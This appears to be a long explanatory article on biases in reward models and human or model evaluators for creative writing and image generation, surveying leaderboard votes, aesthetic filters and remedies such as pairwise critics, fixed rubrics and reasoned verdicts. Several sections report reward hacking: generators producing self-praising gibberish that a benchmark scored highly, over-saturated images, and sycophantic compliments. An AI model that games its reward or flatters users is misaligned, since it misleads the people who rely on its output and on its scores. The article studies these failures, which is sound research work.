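Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes remove the effect of luck, but a variant that won because voters liked its emojis would keep its lead. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers, who can use them to improve their models. A habit that wins votes can therefore influence the next model as well as the current ranking.

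Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further biases among voters. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. But in August 2025 it had dropped the style adjustment from its search leaderboard, after finding that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

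Arena analysed more than 4 million image-generation prompts and introduced separate rankings for seven categories in early 2026. Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits, while Flux-2-dev did well on commercial design and poorly on portraits. Arena also removed about 15% of prompts because they were unsuitable for image generators, such as requests for videos or CVs. Votes on those prompts had been close to random, so removing them raised strong generators' scores and lowered weak ones'.

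Arena's description of these changes includes no adjustment for colour, sharpness or attractive faces, although attractive faces gave one generator a 124-point lead in the simulation by Mannering and colleagues. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertises a smaller difference, a gain of 79 points over the company's previous generator. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 61% of direct comparisons, but the figure doesn't distinguish better drawing from a more popular look.

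### The glossy "AI look"

Many generated pictures have blurred backgrounds, waxy skin and bright, even lighting. In July 2025 the software company Krea and the developer Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator designed to avoid this look. Krea's developers partly blamed the look on the models that other developers use to score the beauty of training images. They singled out the LAION aesthetic predictor, which they said favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and brightness. They considered such scorers useful for discarding bad pictures, but warned that using them to choose good ones builds the scorers' biases into the generator.

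The LAION predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for a picture and estimates the rating people would give it, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its training ratings came mainly from a photography contest site and from people rating AI-generated pictures. In the later stages of training, the developers of Stable Diffusion used only images that the predictor scored above 5.

A cut-off can turn a small difference in average score into a large difference in the share of pictures kept. Suppose pictures with blurred backgrounds average 5.3 and those with sharp backgrounds average 4.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. If a developer keeps only pictures scoring above 6, about 19% of the blurred ones and 8% of the sharp ones pass. The generator then learns from a collection in which the ratio of blurred to sharp backgrounds is more than twice what it was in the original.

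In *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), Jordan Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor and found that filtering with it favoured images whose captions mentioned women and disproportionately removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Among about 330,000 artworks, it rated realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists highest. They traced the training ratings mostly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, a plausible source of these preferences.

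The audit shows which images the filter selects, but not how much the filter contributes to the glossy look. Hong and colleagues produced over-saturated colours by training an existing generator with HPS, so the look can also come from a reward. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to train the same generator on filtered and unfiltered images, each with and without the reward.

Krea instead selected images by hand and collected preferences from people who shared its aesthetic aims. Its developers argued that a model fitted to everyone's taste satisfies nobody, much like the conventional story that won the vote in the earlier example with three raters. Their approach makes the bias deliberate, and it works better for users who share Krea's taste.

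### What developers disclose about their rewards

Moonshot AI's July 2025 report on its language model Kimi K2 describes its rewards for writing and conversation in unusual detail. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a version of the same model acting as critic compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some rubrics cover general values such as clarity and engagement, some are specific to the prompt, and others forbid known tricks for getting a higher score, such as opening with a compliment to the user. Forbidding such compliments addresses part of the sycophancy problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

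The same model writes every answer in the comparison, so a preference for its own work over other models' can't decide the winner. A preference for certain phrasing still can, and training would then reinforce that phrasing. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping this will improve its judgement elsewhere. It is unclear whether skill at recognising a correct proof helps a critic recognise a good story. Moonshot acknowledges in the report that its rules may favour confident answers even when a subject is ambiguous.

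ByteDance's 2025 report on its image generator Seedream 3.0 describes replacing a CLIP-based reward model with a vision-language model. The developers phrase the quality they want to judge as a question and use the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the reward. They enlarged this reward model from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters. Their previous generator, Seedream 2.0, had separate reward models for matching the prompt, beauty and legible text.

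These reports explain how the reward works but give outsiders little to test it with. ByteDance has released neither the reward model nor the human choices behind it, so nobody else can edit a face or a background and see whether the score changes. Moonshot published the weights of the finished Kimi K2, so researchers can test which outputs it favors as a judge, but they can't rerun its training with a different rubric. *Step 3.5 Flash* also doesn't provide the training labels that outsiders would need to look for the raters' biases.

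## Trials of ways to reduce evaluator bias

Some remedies address particular weaknesses in an evaluator: finer human feedback, a correction for attractive faces, training on deliberately damaged videos, and a detector for visible faults. Others change the evaluator's task, so that it compares outputs instead of scoring them, follows criteria written in advance, gives reasons for its verdict, or treats expert human work as the standard. Researchers have tried all of these in training, but they often use a language model to judge the results, and that model may share the bias the remedy targets.

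### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues trained a generator with a critic that reads two texts and scores both. Training requires a reward for every text, so the critic compares each one with a reference, which the algorithm picks at random from the texts the generator wrote for the same prompt. A text earns 1 if the critic scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise.

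Every group supplies a new reference, so the standard rises as the generator improves. Jia and colleagues first considered using the best text from an earlier round, but an improving generator soon surpasses it. A random reference can be unusually good or bad, and then nearly every text gets the same reward. The algorithm therefore drops a prompt if the group's average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6, which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 texts got the same reward.

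A fixed reward of 1 for each text that wins a comparison limits how much a generator can gain from a single trick. A scalar model might score one strange text so far above the others that it would dominate the update. But even with a fixed reward, training still favours a trick that wins every comparison.

The critic was less accurate than a scalar model trained on far more data. On a test set of creative writing, the critic matched the labels on 57.5% of pairs and the scalar model on 64.7%. Jia and colleagues then used each evaluator to train generators, starting from both a raw language model and one they had already fine-tuned.

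| Starting model | Reward in training | WritingBench | The team's own evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Raw | Scalar model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Raw | Pairwise critic | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise critic | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two evaluators rank the rewards differently. WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, gave its highest score to a generator whose answers had begun to degenerate into gibberish. On average, 22% of that generator's response explained or praised its own work, compared with 4% for the generator trained with the critic. The team's own evaluator detected the problem, but it is also a reward model, trained on labelled answers to the same test prompts.

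People compared only the generators that started from the fine-tuned model, on 166 items. They preferred the critic-trained generator to its starting point 47 times and the starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. They preferred the critic-trained generator to the scalar-trained one 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, with 120 ties. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The human results therefore show that training with the critic helped, but not that the critic was a better reward than the scalar model.

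The trial also changed several things at once. The critic compares texts, writes out its reasoning and works with a different training algorithm, so any of these could explain the difference.

### When nearly equal scores look far apart

For images, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, traced some reward hacking to the way GRPO rescales scores. Suppose a reward model gives four similar pictures the scores 3.00, 3.01, 3.01 and 3.04. The mean is 3.015 and the standard deviation is 0.015. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the training values are

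−1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67

Four pictures scored 1, 2, 2 and 5 would receive the same values. Training therefore pushes the generator towards the fourth picture equally hard in both cases, even if its lead of 0.03 comes from slightly richer colour. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage".

One paper tested replacing each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in its group that it beats in direct comparison. An image generator trained on HPSv2 scores began producing severely over-saturated pictures at around step 160, and one trained on UnifiedReward scores drifted towards unnaturally dark pictures. The paper reports that training on win rates avoided both faults.

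This explanation is incomplete because the method also divides win rates by their standard deviation. Converting the four scores above into win rates gives 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the training values become −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. These are almost the same as before, so a trivial lead still earns a large reward. Win rates do limit outliers in larger groups. If one of eight pictures scores far above the rest, and the other seven scores all differ slightly, the top picture's training value is about 2.65 with scores but 1.53 with win rates.

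One experiment separates the effect of using win rates from that of changing the reward model. It keeps UnifiedReward as the evaluator but converts its scores into win rates, whereas the full method uses UnifiedReward-Thinking, which compares two pictures directly.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
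| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking win rates | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

On UniGenBench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed prompts, converting scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and changing the reward model added another 5.1. Most of the measured improvement came with the new reward model, which also agrees with people more often on ordinary preference pairs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call relative comparison the key stabilising factor, and their sample pictures show less darkening with converted scores.

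Models scored all these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored UniGenBench, and people checked its verdicts on only 400 items, where it matched the majority of five annotators 83% of the time. Those items tested whether a picture contained what the prompt asked for, not whether it looked too dark. The quality measures seem to miss the fault under study, since ImageReward and the aesthetic score both rated the HPSv2-trained generator above the untrained one, even though the trained one tends to over-saturate. A panel of people comparing the generators' pictures would be a much better test.

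Comparison also takes longer. The time spent computing rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. Skipping the division would also keep small gaps small, with less computation. The four scores in the example would then give values between −0.015 and 0.025, and a group of nearly identical pictures would hardly affect the generator.

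### Writing the criteria before reading the answer

Generative reward models often write their own criteria. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies a flaw in letting a reward model read an answer before it writes them. The reward model adapts its criteria to favor that answer, which the paper calls principle drift. A generator in training can exploit this with flashy or evasive answers.

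Suppose the prompt asks for a ghost story for young children. After reading a gory story with a shock ending, a judge might list intensity and surprise as its criteria and give the story 9 out of 10. It might also give a gentle story 9, this time listing warmth and clarity. If it had written "mildly frightening, suitable for children, easy to follow" before reading either story, the gory one would have scored much lower.

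Drift is especially harmful in GRPO, which compares scores within a group and so assumes that the evaluator judged every text in the group by the same standard. If each text gets its own criteria, differences in score partly reflect differences between the criteria.

The remedy is to reverse the order. IP-GRM, the reward model from this project, works in two stages:

1. Generate the criteria from the prompt alone, with probability P(criteria | prompt).
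2. Judge the answer by those criteria, with probability P(verdict, score | prompt, criteria, answer).

The first stage writes the criteria without seeing the answer, so for a given prompt, the criteria are independent of the answer. In information theory notation, I(criteria; answer | prompt) = 0. The system can also reuse one set of criteria for every answer in the group, instead of writing 16 sets for 16 answers.

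The project used this 16-billion-parameter reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter generator for creative writing. The paper's lay summary reports steadier training and noticeably better answers on creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks, but doesn't specify whether people or models judged the answers.

The separation prevents an answer from changing the criteria, but the criteria can still be biased. If the reward model lists "vivid sensory detail" for every story prompt, the generator learns to overload its prose with such detail. Flattery can still influence the second stage, because the judge decides what counts as "mildly frightening" after reading the story. Fixed criteria also give a story no credit for succeeding in a way that nobody would have thought to list beforehand.

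Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, fix the criteria even earlier, before training begins. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and another model turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs that check them. The reward is

R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

where s_r is the rubric score, s_c the share of programs that the answer passes, and s_g an overall score from a language model. All three run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall score. Suppose a story fully meets a criterion with weight 3, partly meets one with weight 2 and fails one with weight 1. Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If it passes one of two programs and gets 7 out of 10 overall, then with α = 1 the reward is 0.62.

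The overall score can reflect qualities that no criterion mentions, but it can also bring back a bias toward length or polish. Weng and colleagues reduce α as training continues. They also skip the division by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying gaps.

Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter generator's score on the benchmark Creative Writing v3 from 59.4 to 79.8, and a 30-billion-parameter generator's from 77.3 to 82.6. Scores on WritingBench also rose. Language models judge both benchmarks, and WritingBench rewarded gibberish in the *Writing-Zero* trial, so these gains are weak evidence of better writing. The smaller generator's rise from 83.4 to 86.5 on IFEval is more reliable because programs check the answers, but IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions, not literary quality.

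### Drawing the criteria from human choices

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* derives a rubric from pictures that people have already compared, rather than from a model's general ideas about quality. For each labelled pair, a vision-language model writes five candidate rubrics explaining why people preferred the winner. A separate step then checks whether the model picks that winner when it uses each rubric, and revises or discards the rubrics that fail. A language model merges the remaining rubrics into one, which stays fixed during training.

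Three vision-language models agreed with human labels more often when they used such rubrics, with gains of 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points across all four benchmarks of images and edits. This is direct evidence that the rubrics improved the models as judges.

Without a rubric, reversing the order of two pictures changed the judges' agreement with people by 30 to 35 points. The change was still 28 to 32 points with rubrics written without human-labelled examples, but only 9 to 10 points with rubrics guided by human labels. Writing criteria down evidently does little by itself to reduce this bias, and most of the improvement came from the human labels.

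The paper then used Gemini 3.1 Pro with its rubric to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator's score on GenEval, which checks for requested objects and attributes, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. Its score for short prompts on UniGenBench++, an updated version of the benchmark in the *Pref-GRPO* trial, rose from 61.0 to 65.9. Both scores came from automatic evaluators, so they are clearer evidence of better prompt-following than of better-looking pictures.

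Fixed rubrics have trouble catching flaws that a generator develops after the rubric is written. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds new penalties as training reveals new flaws. For creative writing, one penalty covers dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself. Several others cover excessive length, such as stories that repeat the same confrontation with new villains or continue through several epilogues. These penalties describe the kind of padding as well as the word count, because a rule against length alone might punish a story that needs the space. However, each penalty can be added only after the generator has started to show the flaw.

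### Requiring reasons for the verdict

A model that has to explain its choice might give more weight to plot and character and less to length. The strongest human evidence for this comes from *Rewarding Creativity*, in which Li and colleagues trained a reward model to analyse two continuations of a story before choosing one.

The screenwriters who labelled the team's story pairs had given no reasons for their choices, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write analyses of the pairs. The team kept the roughly 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriters' in both display orders, and trained the reward model to imitate them. In a second stage, the model earned a reward for each correct verdict on the remaining pairs and on pairs that several language models had labelled. Confident mistakes counted 1.5 times as much as uncertain ones, and confident correct verdicts counted half as much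 as usual.

On 500 new pairs, the largest version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scalar model built on the same language model reached 54.1%, which is within the range expected from guessing. This is surprising because a scalar model did as well as the best generative one on LitBench. Something about this task or this scalar model's training probably put it at a disadvantage.

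Li and colleagues then trained a 72-billion-parameter story generator and had people compare its output with that of other generators on 300 new prompts. Each prompt supplied characters, earlier events and an outline for the next part.

| Compared with | New generator preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
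| Ordinary training with the scalar model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

A further comparison changed only the reward model used in training. People preferred the generator trained with the reasoning model over the one trained with the scalar model 62.7% of the time. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because people judged the stories. But the reasoning model also compares two texts, while the scalar model scores one, and it was much more accurate to begin with. The scalar model barely outperformed guessing, so it was easy to beat. The result therefore supports the reasoning model as a whole more than it supports the use of written reasons in particular.

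*RightDiff* (2026) followed reward models over 200 training steps and found that when the models were trained only on verdicts, their explanations drifted away from the differences that mattered. A model trained with an additional reward for good explanations earned about the same reward for its verdicts, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the drift. Simply summing the two rewards worked poorly because a model could still earn some reward for plausible comments when it chose the wrong winner, a loophole that EnGRICH closes.

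In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave a large vision-language model about 80,000 existing image preference pairs, each with the human choice, and had it write reasons for that choice. They then tested whether the model could recover the choice from the images and its own reasons, without the label. About 72% of the explanations passed. They trained a smaller model on these to write its own reasons and scores without being given the human choice.

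This smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with people on 64.2% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. A model of the same size reached 57.4% when trained to imitate judgements the large model made without seeing the human choice. The large model therefore produced better training examples when it was given that choice. Wang and colleagues also show pictures from a generator trained with a scalar reward, which got worse as the reward kept rising, and better pictures from a generator trained with their model. The team chose these pictures as illustrations, and they do not come from a test in which people compared the two generators.

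An explanation written after the choice may not describe its cause. If raters picked a portrait because the face was attractive, a model asked to justify their choice might credit the lighting or the sharpness. This explanation would pass the check, since a comment about lighting can identify the picture they chose. The reward model would then keep the raters' bias and learn to justify it by lighting or sharpness. Researchers could test for this by applying the edits that Mannering and colleagues made to faces and seeing whether the scores still rise with attractiveness.

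### Using expert writing as the standard

A September 2026 project by Meta's researchers was aimed at AI "slop", a common name for bland machine-made text. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Model judges compared the two versions in both orders and preferred the AI-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged.

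The team built a grader to reverse this preference. A language model follows general instructions to write a rubric for each task. The team repeatedly revised those instructions until the rubrics scored the experts' sections above the AI-written ones. In a preliminary test on five papers not used in the revisions, the experts' sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.76 points ahead after seven rounds. The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter generator on the rubrics, looked for new weaknesses in its writing, and revised the instructions again.

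Most of the evidence that this produced better writing comes from the same kind of grader. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the trained generator scored 9.60 for paper sections on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. For stories, its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model scored 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may favour their own generator.

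In the human check, researchers judged sections for their own papers and preferred the trained generator in 16 of 18 judgements. Readers preferred its stories in 19 of 20. These margins are too large to be chance if the judgements are independent. Both comparisons were with the untrained generator, so they show that the writing improved, but not that it approached the work of experts or the strongest models. The finding about judges' preference for AI text also comes from academic prose, where a good introduction has a clearer purpose than a good story.

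Because the expert's text wins every pair, the grader may learn only to tell expert text from AI text. It might reward the omissions and dry transitions typical of computer scientists, even when they don't improve the text. Adding pairs in which experts compare two human-written sections, or two AI-written ones, would help separate how good the writing is from how human it looks.

Researchers who train small models to write long stories have added human-written references to GRPO for another reason. As their generator improved, its stories received increasingly similar scores, and learning slowed. In the earlier example, if a human-written story scoring 4.50 joined the four outputs scored between 3.00 and 3.04, its training value would be 2.0 and theirs would all lie between −0.53 and −0.46. The trivial differences between the outputs would then have little effect, and training would mainly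 push the generator toward the human story. This works only if the reward model prefers the human story. With judges like those in Meta's first test, the human story would often score lowest, and training would push the generator further away from it.

### Do rubrics only move the bias?

A rubric is itself a set of preferences, so using one could replace the judge's bias with that of the rubric's author. Meta's experiment supports this concern. When GPT-5.6 wrote ordinary rubrics for the paper sections, the AI-written version won every comparison, so the experts did worse than they had without a rubric. Novaknown reports that these first rubrics tended to penalise deliberate omissions and reward breadth and fluency.

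*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found something similar on general chat tasks. Principles that models wrote for themselves barely improved their judgements, but the improvement was significant when the researchers kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. This filter used the known answers, so some of the gain may come from principles that hinted at the right choice for a particular pair. Even so, the experiment shows that the content of the principles matters more than having them.

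Rubrics are usually defended because people can read them and remove the biases they find. A developer can delete "covers every aspect of the topic" from a rubric for short stories, while the same preference is hard to find inside a scalar model. But a biased criterion often looks reasonable. Breadth seems desirable in an introduction, and Meta's researchers discovered that it was a problem only by testing the rubrics against expert writing. Reading a rubric is therefore a poor substitute for checking its results against human choices, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does with labelled pictures.

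Those choices have biases too. A rubric derived from people who prefer attractive faces will probably reward attractive faces, perhaps under the heading of "appealing subject". The objection is correct that somebody's taste always enters the score, but rubrics make it easier to decide whose taste that should be, and to change the decision later without collecting new labels.

### One average taste or many personal ones

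If a reward model's score has to reflect somebody's taste, it could reflect the user's. In the earlier example of three raters and four stories, a single reward model chose the conventional story, which was nobody's favourite. With separate reward models, each rater would get their favourite. If each rater valued their first to fourth choices at 10, 4, 3 and 2 points, average enjoyment would rise from 4 to 10. If the values were 10, 9, 1 and 0, it would rise only from 9 to 10. Personal reward models are therefore most useful where people disagree strongly and nobody much likes the compromise.

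One way to reduce evaluator bias is to let users state their criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model to follow principles written in ordinary language, so a user could ask for spare prose or an unhappy ending without retraining it. The paper argues that stating principles also counters biases that reward models otherwise learn from preference data. It tests the model on pairs in which one answer is short and correct and the other is detailed, well formatted and wrong. These pairs are a good test of whether the model resists formatting, but because each has a correct answer, they don't test whether it can follow a reader's taste in fiction.

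*RLBFF* (2025) also lets users choose criteria when the model scores a text. Its benchmark pairs a response that meets a stated criterion with one that doesn't, as judged unanimously by three human annotators. The reward model has to pick the right response in both display orders. The criteria concern faults such as repetition, awkward phrasing and missing information. Three people are much more likely to agree about those than about whether a joke is funny, so a model that does well on this benchmark may still be poor at predicting personal taste.

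Stated criteria also miss preferences that people can't put into words. The alternative is to learn from each person's choices, as *Personalize at Test Time* does with frequent users of an image site, but one person supplies few labels. If a user picks the picture they truly prefer three times out of four, 50 choices provide at most about 9.4 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 700 equally likely taste profiles under ideal conditions. A practical system would have to start from a shared reward model and adjust it for each user, so the shared model's biases would remain wherever the user's choices didn't correct them.

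A personal reward model doesn't remove biases that its user shares with most other people, which might include favouring attractive faces or longer answers. A reward model fitted to one person's immediate approval could also learn which compliments that person likes, and so worsen the kind of flattery seen in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. The harm may be small for a story or a picture, since enjoyment is much of the purpose, but a writer who wants honest criticism of a draft needs a reward that doesn't depend on how pleasant the criticism is to read.
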